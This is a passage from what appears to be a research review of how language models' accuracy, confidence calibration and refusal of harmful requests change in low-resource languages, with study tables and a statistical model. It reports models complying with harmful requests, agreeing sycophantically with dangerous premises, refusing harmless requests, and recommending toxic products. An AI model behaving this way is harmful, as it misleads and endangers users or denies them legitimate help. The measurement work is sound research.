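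Differences between languages can inflate AUROC in a similar way. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in English with 90% accuracy and 100 in Swahili with 50% accuracy, and its confidence in each answer equals its average accuracy in that language. The AUROC is 50% within each language. If researchers pool the two languages, it rises to about 74%, because right answers are more likely than wrong ones to be in English. AUROC is therefore more informative when researchers calculate it separately for each language.

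### Too little confidence or too much

On a sample of Belebele questions, Llama 3 was underconfident, while Aya, a model family that Cohere built for multilingual use, was overconfident. Llama 3 got 68.6% right with an average confidence of 58.3%, and Aya got 67.8% right with an average confidence of 82.5%. Aya is overconfident in English too.

Some of Llama 3's underconfidence may reflect uncertainty about the answer format rather than about which answer is right. Its average confidence on Japanese exam questions is 24.0%, but the highest of four probabilities that add up to 100% must be at least 25%. Some of the probability must therefore have gone to tokens other than the four option letters.

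Du and colleagues tested 25 newer models that choose among fixed options and found that confidence fell by an average of 1.8 points outside English, while accuracy fell by 3.5. Underconfidence isn't the usual pattern in such models. Training may raise confidence without a matching gain in accuracy. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues found that confidence can rise significantly after instruction tuning, even in low-resource languages.

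Llama 3 becomes heavily overconfident in Bengali when it has to write out an answer. Zhou and colleagues gave it 250 school mathematics problems in each of eight languages and let it show its working. One of their measures of confidence was the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the tokens in its response. In English, the model solved 65.6% of the problems and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 18.9%. In Bengali, it solved 14.0% and had an ECE of 73.3%, which implies an average confidence of about 87% if nearly all the error was overconfidence. On a smaller set of 100 Bengali problems, it solved 18% and had an ECE of 69.1%.

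The two confidence scores probably measure different things. On a multiple-choice question, the probability reflects the model's choice among the options. In a worked solution, most tokens are easy to predict from the ones before them, whether or not the reasoning is sound. A model that misreads a Bengali problem can still write a fluent solution to the wrong problem and give nearly every token a high probability.

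Measured calibration depends heavily on how confidence is measured, even on the same problems. When Zhou and colleagues asked Llama 3 to rate its confidence from 1 to 9, its ECE was 30.4% in Bengali and 12.8% in English. When they asked it in English whether its proposed answer was correct, and used the probability of "True" as its confidence, its ECE was 12.2% in Bengali and 11.0% in English. They suggest that the English wording of the follow-up question mostly determines the second measure. But Llama 3's accuracy in Bengali was only 14%, so the lower ECE could also come from giving almost every answer low confidence, which would be well calibrated but not very useful.

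On open-ended factual questions, Llama 3's expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 17.6% in English and 35.4% across six other languages. None of the six is low-resource by web share, and the highest ECE was in Japanese. Bengali is the only language in the two open-ended tests that is near the low-resource cut-off. The tests are good evidence that calibration is worse outside English, but they provide little evidence about languages such as Yoruba or Khmer.

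### Current commercial models

Confidence falls in recent commercial models too. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, Microsoft-Decision-1 and Perplexity Decider, which return a probability for each option in a fixed set. The models sorted 1,000 voice assistant requests, each presented in 51 languages, into 59 types. Yao and colleagues counted how often confidence reached 90%, a level at which a company might let software act on the answer without asking a person.

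gpt-6-luna's confidence reached the 90% threshold on 59% of English requests, 36% of Swahili ones and 27% of Javanese ones. Some of this drop was appropriate, because its accuracy was also lower in Swahili, at about 66% compared with 78% in English. But its confidence was lower even when its answer was right. It correctly recognised one request for the time in all three languages, with 98% confidence in English, 52% in Swahili and 30% in Javanese. Among requests it classified correctly in both English and another language, the English version reached the threshold more often, by an average of 11.2 percentage points. The difference was 11.7 points for Microsoft's model and 8.6 for Perplexity's.

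ECE reflects almost none of this. For gpt-6-luna, it was 4.0% in English and within 1.8 percentage points of that in every other language. The model's confidence fell about as much as its accuracy, but it fell on many right answers as well as wrong ones. As a result, 32% of all Swahili requests had a correct answer with confidence below the threshold, compared with 22% in English.

On this task, the harm was mostly inconvenience, because answers above the threshold were rarely wrong. Their error rate was at most 8.2% for any model and language. On a harder task, judging how one sentence related to another, 29% of gpt-6-luna's answers above the threshold were wrong in Urdu. A company can't assume that a threshold that is safe for sorting requests will also be safe for a task that needs finer judgement.

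The voice-assistant requests were translated from English, so unnatural translations could explain some of the lower confidence. Yao and colleagues also used 622 requests by native speakers of 16 African languages, with human translations into English. The models were still more confident in English. On requests they classified correctly in both versions, their confidence reached the threshold 25 to 33 points more often for the English translation than for the original. So translation into the low-resource language can't be the whole explanation.

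Research on Indonesia's regional languages found a similar split between calibration and discrimination. According to Yao and colleagues, Fadli and colleagues (2026) found that the calibration error of Jev, another model that chooses among fixed options, was no higher in these languages than in Indonesian, but that its confidence was worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

### Reasoning in English

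A model's confidence may be more reliable if the model reasons in English. *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning* (Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of estimating a model's uncertainty across 22 languages. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering multiple-choice questions. When the questions stayed in a low-resource language but the models reasoned in English, the uncertainty estimates improved substantially, and the gap between low- and high-resource languages closed. Alfarano and colleagues conclude that models largely understand questions in low-resource languages but have trouble generating text in them.

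That explanation doesn't fit every model. In the multiple-choice tests by Zhou and colleagues, Llama 3 only had to answer with a letter, but it did little better than guessing in Yoruba, which suggests it often failed to understand the questions. Reasoning in English can't help much with a question the model has misunderstood, so the benefit probably depends on how well the model reads the language.

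The best measure of confidence also depends on the model's size. Alfarano and colleagues found that methods based on token probabilities worked best for smaller models, while larger models did better when they stated their own uncertainty. A study that applies one method to all models could therefore make some look less reliable than they would with a better-suited method.

Translating the whole question into English can improve accuracy while making calibration worse. Mitra and Agrawal (2026), in *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability*, tested this on Qwen3-4B, a small model. On Belebele questions in Urdu and Yoruba, translation raised accuracy from 46.0% to 85.4% and lowered ECE from 9.4% to 6.5%. On harder questions from a shortened MMLU-ProX, it raised accuracy from 28.6% to 35.9%, but ECE also rose, from 12.8% to 18.2%.

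Even without translation, Qwen3-4B was 34 points less accurate on Belebele in Urdu and Yoruba than in a group of high-resource languages, but its ECE was almost the same (9.4% and 9.1%). Mitra and Agrawal measured ECE after temperature scaling, which rescales a model's probabilities to fit a sample of questions with known answers. Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the options, so it can bring average confidence closer to accuracy without improving accuracy.

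## Do models refuse harmful requests less reliably in low-resource languages?

Small models that anyone can download refuse far fewer harmful requests in low-resource languages than in English. Commercial models show no consistent decline, and some give unsafe answers most often in English. Part of the difference is that when a small model doesn't refuse a request in a language like Somali, its reply is often too garbled to help anyone.

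Most researchers who have looked for less reliable refusals in low-resource languages have found them. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies and concluded that safety is weaker in these languages. But many of those studies tried to defeat models' safeguards, and the reviewers searched for terms such as "adversarial attack", so failures may be over-represented. Tests that use plain requests better reflect ordinary use.

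### Three open models in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues found the clearest decline with such a test. They put 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests to three open models in each of 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. Except in the last row, the table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model refused.

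| Language or group | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.5 | 92.7 | 97.9 |
| Average, 10 high-resource languages | 85.6 | 83.5 | 94.5 |
| Average, 7 medium-resource languages | 74.4 | 69.8 | 92.5 |
| Average, 6 low-resource languages | 28.8 | 32.5 | 70.3 |
| Japanese | 80.8 | 57.0 | 89.7 |
| Swahili | 22.9 | 38.6 | 86.2 |
| Khmer | 31.1 | 44.8 | 74.3 |
| Burmese | 29.5 | 40.2 | 54.9 |
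| Yoruba | 43.5 | 20.8 | 66.6 |
| Amharic | 4.4 | 9.8 | 72.7 |
| Harmless requests refused, low-resource average | 13.5 | 5.9 | 10.1 |

The models refused about 1% of harmless requests in high-resource languages and 9.8% in low-resource ones. They also refused fewer harmful requests in low-resource languages, and this drop was much larger than the rise in refusals of harmless requests. In Amharic, Qwen refused slightly more harmless requests (5.4%) than harmful ones. Yoruba accounts for much of the rise in refusals of harmless requests. Without it, the low-resource average for harmless requests drops to 6.5%, while the average for harmful requests stays at 43.9%.

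Refusals don't always become much less reliable in languages with a small web share. In Swahili, Gemma refused 86.2% of harmful requests and only 1.0% of harmless ones, which is better than Llama's average in high-resource languages. Llama refused only 57.0% of harmful requests in Japanese, even though Japanese has a large web share.

The true decline may be larger, because the automatic judge overcounted refusals in low-resource languages. Of the 600 low-resource replies that people also checked, the judge labeled 146 as refusals and the people labeled 127. If the same proportion held for harmful requests alone, the low-resource average would be about 38% instead of 43.9%. Nobody checked the high-resource labels in the same way, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

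Google Translate produced the non-English requests, and bad translations could have hidden the harm in some of them. To check, Aziz and colleagues translated the requests back into English and measured how closely their meaning matched the originals. The match was worst for Khmer, yet all three models refused more harmful requests in Khmer than in Amharic. Poor translation therefore doesn't explain the difference in refusals between these two languages, although back-translation can't show whether the wording would seem natural to a native speaker.

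The same models did much worse on requests designed for Indonesia, which native speakers wrote or edited in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Qwen refused 6.0% of the harmful ones, Gemma 14.9% and Llama 16.2%. Some of the requests concerned local matters such as regional separatism and religious sensitivities, where the harm is less obvious than in a request for a weapon. There are no results for the same requests in English, so the effect of the language can't be separated from the effect of the subject. But tests translated from English may overstate how well models handle local harms.

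A test that only counts refusals would miss some local harms. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, Inuwa-Dutse (2025) found that gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, recommended toxic local products in Hausa as safe for people. Someone could receive that advice after asking in good faith.

### Commercial models in ten languages

The strongest evidence against a general decline comes from Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* They tested 16 models from five companies on MultiJail, a set of 315 English requests with translations into nine languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. They ran most of the models at four randomness settings, which made 61 configurations in total. Each configuration received every request ten times in each language, giving 1.9 million responses. Most of the models were the companies' smaller, faster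 ones, such as GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Developer | Configurations | Unsafe answers, all languages (%) | Configurations least safe in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 | 4.2–6.6 | 0 |
| Google | 24 | 3.5–11.8 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 2.3–4.4 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 2.9–3.0 | 4 |
| xAI (Grok) | 16 | 5.3–28.1 | 16 |

In 22 of the 61 configurations, English had the highest rate of unsafe answers of all ten languages. Configurations of the same model tend to behave alike, so the 22 results are not independent. With one configuration per model, 6 of the 16 models were least safe in English.

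Grok has the largest reversal, giving fewer unsafe answers in Bengali than in English. Its versions that don't reason before answering gave unsafe answers to 35.4% of requests in English and 18.8% in Bengali. Its reasoning versions did so for 10.0% in English and 6.8% in Bengali. Even in Bengali, the non-reasoning versions gave unsafe answers at a higher rate than any configuration from the other four companies did overall.

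Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with 53 of the configurations on XSafety, another multilingual set of requests. English was again the least safe language for 22 of them, but this group had gained eight OpenAI configurations and lost eight Grok ones. The reversal therefore occurs on more than one set of requests, though which company's models show it seems to depend on the requests used.

### Separating the model, the request and the language

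A raw rate of unsafe answers combines several things. A model may be weak in general, a request may be hard to recognise as harmful in any language, or a single translation may be bad. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the pupils and the difficulty of the questions together. Their equation for the probability that a model responds safely is

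$$P(\text{safe})=\sigma\Bigl(\alpha_i\bigl[(\theta_j+\delta_{jL})-(\beta_i+\gamma_L+\tau_{iL})\bigr]\Bigr).$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50% and larger numbers approaching 100%. Inside the first round brackets, $\theta_j$ is the model's robustness in English, and $\delta_{jL}$ is how much more or less robust this particular model is in language *L*.

The terms in the other round brackets describe how difficult it is to respond safely. $\beta_i$ is the difficulty of request *i* in English. The language difficulty, $\gamma_L$, is the same for every model and every request in a language. The prompt-specific gap, $\tau_{iL}$, is any further difficulty that one request has in one language. $\alpha_i$ sets how sharply a request separates robust models from weak ones.

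Suppose that α is 1, a model's robustness is 3 and a request's hardness is 1. In English, robustness exceeds hardness by 2, and the model responds safely 88% of the time. Suppose that in Swahili the model is 0.5 less robust, the language adds 0.3 to the hardness, and the request's gap adds another 0.2. Robustness then exceeds hardness by only 1, and the model responds safely 73% of the time. If the request's gap were 2.2 instead, the same model would respond safely in Swahili only 27% of the time.

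Many combinations of terms could produce the same answers. For example, adding 1 to a language's difficulty and subtracting 1 from every gap in that language leaves the answers unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore set all the language terms to zero for English and chose as anchors the 40 requests whose difficulty varied least between languages. They held the gaps for these anchors close to zero and assumed that most other gaps were small.

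The method doesn't always choose anchors reliably. It picked worse anchors than chance in a simulation where half of the requests had gaps, all in the same direction, but better ones when the simulated gaps resembled those in the real data. The count of 22 is more reliable than the division between language difficulty and prompt-specific gaps, because it also appears in the raw rates. It stays between 19 and 22 when another language replaces English as the reference.

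The gaps show a weakness in low-resource languages that the average rates do not show. A commercial model can have a good average in Javanese and still handle particular requests much worse than in English. With each language's general difficulty accounted for, 44% of the non-anchor requests were still harder in Javanese than in English, as were 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in each of the other seven languages. The largest gaps were more often in requests about theft and weapons than in requests about discrimination. Including the gaps in the equation raised its AUROC from 88.8% to 94.0% when predicting answers it had not been fitted to.

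Answers to the same request also varied more in low-resource languages. Zhang and colleagues measured this variation with entropy, which is zero when all ten answers to a request are safe or all are unsafe, and highest when they split evenly. Entropy was lowest in English and higher in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Sending each request only once is therefore least dependable as a test in these languages, because a model that refused the first time might comply the next.

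### Incomprehension, mistranslation and the judge

A model might appear safer in Bengali because it doesn't understand the request. Zhang and colleagues checked for this in the Grok models by having another model flag replies that showed a failure to understand the language. It flagged 4.0% of Javanese replies, 1.8% of Swahili ones and 0.7% of Bengali ones. Without these replies and a few that the service had blocked, the unsafe rate was 22.3% in English, 16.1% in Javanese, 15.0% in Swahili and 12.5% in Bengali.

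The check counted every refusal as a sign of understanding, so a model that only half understood a request and refused as a precaution would have passed. Harmless requests helped to reveal this for Yoruba in the test by Aziz and colleagues, but Zhang and colleagues didn't include a separate set of them. Grok may recognise harm better in Bengali, or it may refuse more requests of every kind.

Mistranslation explains some individual failures but little of the overall pattern. Native speakers found significant errors in 40 of 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and lesser problems in another 66. Some errors removed the harmful meaning, so a model could be marked as unsafe for answering a fairly harmless question. But across all the requests, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the prompt-specific gaps.

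Some requests may also have fitted one culture better than another. The native speakers judged that 12 of 30 perfectly translated requests with extreme gaps involved a foreign concept or had become less threatening. The sample is small, so cultural fit is only a possible explanation for the largest gaps.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judged the answers. Two of the researchers checked 300 of its verdicts and agreed with 93.2% and 96.6% of them, although they relied on Google Translate for most languages. They also compared its verdicts with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 9,450 answers. The three models' verdicts on whether an answer was safe differed for 16.0% of the Javanese answers and 9.5% of the English ones.

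The choice of judge matters most for models with few unsafe answers. When Claude replaced GPT-5.2 as the judge, the unsafe rate of one GPT-4o mini configuration rose from 6.6% to 9.7%. A 3-point change could alter which language looks least safe for such a model, but it is much smaller than the 17-point difference between English and Bengali in the non-reasoning Grok models.

### What companies report

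Companies' own safety tests can leave out the languages where problems are most likely. In September 2026, Anthropic published results for harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, none of which is low-resource by web share. An answer counted as harmless if it didn't help with the harm, whether the model refused or steered the conversation somewhere safer. Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to 94.7% of these requests without a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) and 99.5% with the one Anthropic uses in its own app. It wrongly declined none of the harmless requests without the system prompt and 0.3% with it.

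Anthropic reports only the average over the seven languages, which could conceal a serious weakness in one of them. Without a system prompt, 5.3% of the answers were harmful. If each language had the same number of requests and every harmful answer was in Hindi, the rate in Hindi would be

$$7\times 5.33\%=37\%.$$

Such an extreme split is unlikely, but the published average doesn't exclude it. With the app's instructions, the same calculation gives a much lower maximum unsafe rate of 3.3% for any of the seven languages, though this result doesn't cover Amharic or Khmer.

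### English and Somali

In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) gave four open models 100 harmful requests in English and the same requests in Somali. Dahir, a native Somali speaker, verified the translations. Another model classified each reply as a refusal, compliance or unclear. Incoherent, off-topic and wrong-language replies counted as unclear rather than as compliance. Dahir also gave the models 50 harmless requests in Somali and rated whether each answer was helpful.

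| Model | Refused, English | Refused, Somali | Complied, Somali | Unclear, Somali | Helpful on harmless Somali requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 60 | 10 | 30 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 71 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 7 | 12 | 81 | 2 |
| Aya-23-8B | 83 | 5 | 4 | 91 | 2 |

Llama's refusal rate was 93 percentage points lower in Somali than in English, but most of its Somali replies were unclear, and it complied with only 12 of the 100 requests. Aya complied with 17 requests in English and fewer in Somali. Across all four models, 30 replies to the Somali requests counted as compliance, but only nine were coherent passages mainly in Somali. All nine came from Gemma, which was also the most helpful model on harmless requests. Improving a model's Somali can therefore make its failures more dangerous unless its refusals improve too.

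Aya refused 34% of the harmless Somali requests but only 5% of the harmful ones. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Dahir labelled the harmless set by hand and a model labelled most of the harmful set. Still, Aya's refusals in Somali seem to have depended little on whether the request was harmful.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the replies but declined to label 34 of the 800, so Dahir labelled those. Dahir also checked 74 other replies and agreed with the model on all of them, probably because most cases were easy, since a short refusal is hard to confuse with gibberish. Dahir could also see the model's labels while checking them.

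### Agreement with dangerous premises

Researchers can avoid the problem of garbled replies by giving a model two ready-made answers and measuring which one it assigns a higher probability. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, used this method to study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user whether or not the user is right. They tested six open models in 38 languages on 33 topics, from entertainment to illegal activities. One answer endorsed the user's opinion, and the other refused or disagreed. A model counted as agreeing if it gave the endorsement a higher average log-probability per token.

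Shah and colleagues classed 19 languages as high-resource, 14 as low-resource and five as "zero-shot", meaning almost absent from instruction training. The low-resource group includes Hindi, which is medium-resource by web share, and the zero-shot group includes Khmer and Burmese. All six models agreed more often in the zero-shot languages than in the high-resource ones, by 11.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B at the low end and 36.4 for Sarvam-M, which specialises in Indian languages, at the high end. On dangerous topics, several models preferred the agreeing answer more than 70% of the time in the zero-shot languages.

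Two models refused harmful requests about as reliably in the low-resource group as in high-resource languages. The rate of agreeing to these requests was 0.8 points higher in the low-resource group for Gemma 3 12B and 1.0 point lower for Sarvam-M. Shah and colleagues attribute this to training aimed at those languages, and the large increases in agreement in languages outside that training fit their explanation.

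Agreement rose about as much on neutral topics as on safety-critical ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose by 18.2 points on neutral topics and 19.8 on safety-critical ones. The change therefore seems to be a general shift towards agreement rather than a specific loss of caution about danger.

Some of this result may also come from the scoring. When a Khmer word breaks into many tokens, the later ones can be easy to predict from the earlier ones, so an answer with more of these easy tokens gets a higher average score, whatever it means. The test also can't show what the model would have written itself, because each answer was fixed in advance. The Somali results suggest that a model could give a higher score to the agreeing answer and still be unable to write one.

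### Why open and closed models differ

Much of the difference between the studies probably comes from how well the models handle the languages. Only 0.7% of the answers in Zhang and colleagues' study were missing, irrelevant or incoherent, whereas between 30% and 91% of the Somali replies were unclear. Three of Dahir's four models are the ones that Aziz and colleagues tested, so some of the non-refusals that Aziz and colleagues recorded in languages such as Amharic were probably also garbled text. They used only two labels, refusal and non-refusal, so the number of garbled replies is unknown.

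Zhang and colleagues exclude incoherent answers, while a simple refusal rate counts them as failures to refuse. With incoherent answers excluded from the Somali results, Gemma and Qwen complied in about 14% of their clear replies, compared with 0% and 4%, respectively, in English. Llama complied in 12 of 19 clear replies and Aya in 4 of 9, but these samples are too small to give reliable rates. All four models still look less safe in Somali than in English, but Qwen's decline is far smaller than its 71-point drop in refusal rate suggests.

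The studies also cover different languages. Zhang and colleagues included Swahili but none of the other five low-resource languages that Aziz and colleagues used. The Zhang results therefore don't show how commercial models behave in Amharic, Burmese, Khmer or Yoruba, where a decline may be more likely.

Whether a model's weights are public probably doesn't determine how reliably it refuses harmful requests in low-resource languages. Gemma is open and refused 86.2% of harmful requests in Swahili. DeepSeek's weights are also public, although Zhang and colleagues group it with the closed models, and all four of its configurations were least safe in English. The open models in the other studies are small, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, so size and training may explain differences that seem to come from openness.

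A model's safety in English also affects the comparison. Llama refused all of Dahir's English requests, so its refusal rate could only stay the same or fall in Somali. A Grok model that gives unsafe answers to a third of English requests could do much better in other languages. Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies may also balance helpfulness and safety differently, but they don't have an explanation for the reversal.

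Commercial services can add protections around a model, such as the instructions in Anthropic's app, while people who download a model must add their own. These protections don't explain Grok's reversal, because the service blocked fewer than 1% of the requests in each of the four languages checked. To tell the remaining explanations apart, researchers would need to give open and commercial models the same harmful and harmless requests in languages such as Amharic and Khmer, and have the same judge assess all the replies, labeling garbled ones separately.

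## Do the three declines occur in the same models and languages?

The three declines only partly occur in the same models and languages. Models lose accuracy in nearly every low-resource language, and their overconfidence usually grows most where they lose the most accuracy. Refusals are harder to predict, because two models can lose accuracy in the same languages while one answers more harmful requests and the other refuses more harmless ones. There seems to be no published study that measures factual accuracy, calibration and refusal together in models that write their own answers, so most of the evidence comes from studies of two of the three.

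### Three ways the declines could be connected

The three declines could have a common cause. If a model is trained on little Swahili text, it may represent Swahili so poorly that it answers fewer questions correctly, is worse at judging whether its answers are correct, and recognises fewer harmful requests. The declines would then be large in the same languages and the same models, and training on more Swahili text should reduce all three.

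They could instead form a chain, in which the loss of accuracy itself produces the miscalibration. If a model misreads a question and answers the wrong one, its accuracy falls, but its confidence may stay where it was. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) describes a case like this. A model's written reasoning considered several readings of a Swahili question, yet its final answer was confident and mentioned no doubt. If *k* is the share of the accuracy loss that confidence follows, then

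$$\text{overconfidence growth}=(1-k)\times\text{accuracy loss}.$$

When *k* is 0, confidence doesn't change, so each point of accuracy lost adds a point of overconfidence, while at a *k* of 1 overconfidence doesn't grow. In a simple chain, *k* is the same in every model and language, so equal accuracy losses should bring equal increases in overconfidence, and restoring accuracy should restore calibration. The chain could extend to refusals, because a model that misinterprets a request may not detect that it is harmful.

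The declines could also have separate causes that tend to occur together in languages with little web text. Such languages also tend to have few examples of refusals in post-training, and tokenizers tend to split their words into many tokens. Accuracy might fall because of the shortage of text, and refusals because of the shortage of examples. The declines would still be correlated across languages, but a developer could fix one without changing the others.

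Since all of these predict a correlation across languages, finding one settles little. Cases where one measure changes and another doesn't are more informative.

### Twenty-five models on the same questions

Du and colleagues came closest to testing the three declines together. They studied 25 decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing an answer and have 26 to 57 billion weights. The test had 1,880 items in English and 23,746 matching items in 13 other languages, covering knowledge, reasoning, content safety and four other categories.

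This study tests safety by asking the model to classify whether a request or passage is harmful or toxic. It therefore measures accuracy and calibration on safety questions, but not the harmful-refusal rate. A model that labels a request correctly might still comply with it. Aziz and colleagues could detect harmfulness in the internal activations of models that went on to answer.

The table shows the average change from English, in percentage points. The AUROC column gives the difference between the published figures for the two languages.

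| Language | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence growth | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | +2.7 | −4.2 |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | +3.5 | −2.6 |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | +2.7 | −2.4 |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | +2.0 | −3.0 |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| Vietnamese | −2.6 | −1.4 | +1.2 | −1.5 |
| Indonesian | −2.3 | −0.8 | +1.5 | −1.1 |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | +1.2 | −2.7 |
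| Russian | −2.0 | −0.8 | +1.3 | −1.0 |
| French | −1.8 | −0.9 | +0.9 | −1.6 |
| Spanish | −1.8 | −0.9 | +0.9 | −2.9 |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | +0.8 | −2.1 |
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | +0.3 | −1.3 |
| Mean | −3.5 | −1.8 | +1.6 | −2.2 |

Every model lost accuracy in every language, and overconfidence grew in 301 of the 325 combinations of model and language. In English, average confidence was 0.4 points above accuracy, so most of the overconfidence in other languages is not present in English.

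In Arabic, accuracy fell by 4.1 points and confidence by 1.8, so overconfidence grew by 2.3 points. In Tamil, accuracy fell by 7.8 points, almost twice as much, but overconfidence grew only slightly more than in Arabic because the drop in confidence was 64% as large as the drop in accuracy, compared with 44% in Arabic.

How far confidence falls along with accuracy also depends on the task. On reasoning questions, both fell by an average of 1.4 points. On knowledge questions, accuracy fell by 6.5 points and confidence by 3.3, and on safety questions accuracy fell by 4.3 points and confidence by only 1.3. The size of the accuracy loss doesn't explain these differences, so a simple chain from lower accuracy to overconfidence can't account for them. Reasoning accuracy fell by about 4 points in both Swahili and Tamil, close to the average fall for safety, but overconfidence grew little or not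 at all.

Overconfidence grew most on the Swahili safety questions, by 11.6 points. Accuracy there fell by 15 points, which implies that confidence fell by only 3 or 4. A company that used such a model to filter Swahili messages would get many more wrong verdicts than in English, with almost the same confidence.

### How much of the link is arithmetic?

Overconfidence also grows more in languages where accuracy falls more. The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.95, where 1 means that both rank the 13 languages in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. This seems to strongly support a chain or a common cause.

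But part of the correlation is built in, because overconfidence growth is calculated from the accuracy loss. The ordinary correlation, which uses the sizes of the changes instead of their order, is about 0.92. Randomly shuffling the 13 confidence changes among the languages and recalculating the growth would still give an average correlation of about 0.85. A high correlation was therefore likely even if the changes in confidence were unrelated to the changes in accuracy.

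AUROC doesn't contain the accuracy loss in this way. The fall in AUROC has a rank correlation of only about 0.44 with the accuracy loss, which could easily be chance with 13 languages. For example, AUROC fell by similar amounts in Spanish (2.9 points) and Swahili (2.6 points), but accuracy fell by 1.8 points in Spanish and 7.3 in Swahili. The three languages with the largest accuracy losses all had above-average falls in AUROC, though, so there may be a real but modest link.

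Models with similar losses of accuracy can also differ in how much their overconfidence grows. Two of the 25 models, d3-ultra and Jeffan-27B-1211, start from the same base model, Qwen3.8. In Tamil, d3-ultra lost 16.1 points of accuracy and Jeffan lost 15.0. Overconfidence grew by 10.9 points in d3-ultra but by 2.8 in Jeffan, because Jeffan's confidence fell by about 12 points.

Du and colleagues found that language and base model together explained 94% of the variation in accuracy loss across the 325 combinations, while differences between models with the same base explained 3%. For overconfidence growth, the figures were 62% and 22%. Post-training therefore seems to affect overconfidence growth much more than accuracy loss. Consistent with this, Du and colleagues improved calibration more easily than accuracy in their own training runs.

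### Swahili, Tamil and the translator

The averages by category seem to clearly indicate that the declines in safety and knowledge accuracy have separate causes. Safety accuracy fell by 15 points in Swahili but only 5 in Tamil, while knowledge accuracy fell by 13 points in Swahili and 20 in Tamil. If both declines had the same cause, the same language should have had the larger drop in both categories.

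Much of the safety difference comes from one test of toxic text, RTP-LX, on which accuracy in Swahili fell by 37 points. If the category average gives equal weight to the three safety tests that include Swahili, RTP-LX accounts for about 12 of the 15 points. RTP-LX is also a questionable measure, because the models agreed with its labels on only 56.6% of the English items. People translated the Swahili version, while Du and colleagues used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to translate the Tamil one.

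The researchers used a paired control to check whether this matters. They took questions from Belebele, the reading test, and XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. All 25 models answered the same questions in English, in the existing human translation and in a new translation by GPT-6 Astra. Accuracy was higher on the machine translation than on the human one in all 23 combinations of test and language, and in 12 of them the difference was too large to attribute to the choice of questions. The table shows some of the results, with accuracy in per cent and overconfidence (confidence minus accuracy) in percentage points.

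| Test and language | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, human translation | Accuracy, machine translation | Overconfidence, human | Overconfidence, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele, Tamil | 98.8 | 83.5 | 92.6 | +3.9 | +0.6 |
| Belebele, Swahili | 98.8 | 95.0 | 98.1 | −1.0 | −1.9 |
| Belebele, German | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.0 | −2.7 | −1.8 |
| XNLI, Vietnamese | 91.2 | 76.8 | 86.2 | +8.2 | +2.4 |
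| XNLI, Arabic | 91.2 | 78.2 | 87.9 | +5.8 | +0.6 |
| XNLI, Swahili | 91.2 | 80.0 | 84.4 | +2.9 | +2.7 |

In Tamil, changing the translator removed more than half of the measured loss on Belebele. A 10-point difference in safety between Swahili and Tamil could therefore come largely from the translations.

Neither the human nor the machine translation is clearly the right one. A human translation can contain mistakes, and *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) estimates that translation errors lower measured accuracy by about 6 to 8 points. A machine translation can help the model by staying too close to the English wording. *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (2026), a study of Chinese tests, warns that scores on translated questions may partly reflect these leftover English cues. Du and colleagues favour this explanation for their results.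 But the control used a single machine translator, no native speaker reviewed the new translations, and neither test was about safety.

PolyGuardPrompts, a set of requests to label as harmful or harmless, allows a better comparison of the two languages because GPT-6 Astra translated both the Swahili and the Tamil versions. Accuracy fell by 6.8 points in Tamil and by less than 2 points in Swahili. The contrast disappears because Tamil is weaker on this task, as it is on knowledge.

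The average 20-point loss in Tamil knowledge also depends partly on one base model. The eight models that start from Qwen3.8 lost 33 points, while those that start from Google's Gemma 4 lost 13. For these reasons, the Swahili and Tamil averages are weak evidence that the declines have separate causes.

The paired control gives some support to a chain. It changed only the wording of the questions, not the models, their training or the language. Accuracy rose, and overconfidence shrank in most of the combinations where models had been overconfident. On Vietnamese XNLI, accuracy rose by 9.4 points and overconfidence fell by 5.8. Models may therefore become overconfident partly because they misread unfamiliar wording. On Swahili XNLI, however, accuracy rose by 4.4 points and overconfidence hardly changed.

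### Accuracy and refusal in the same models

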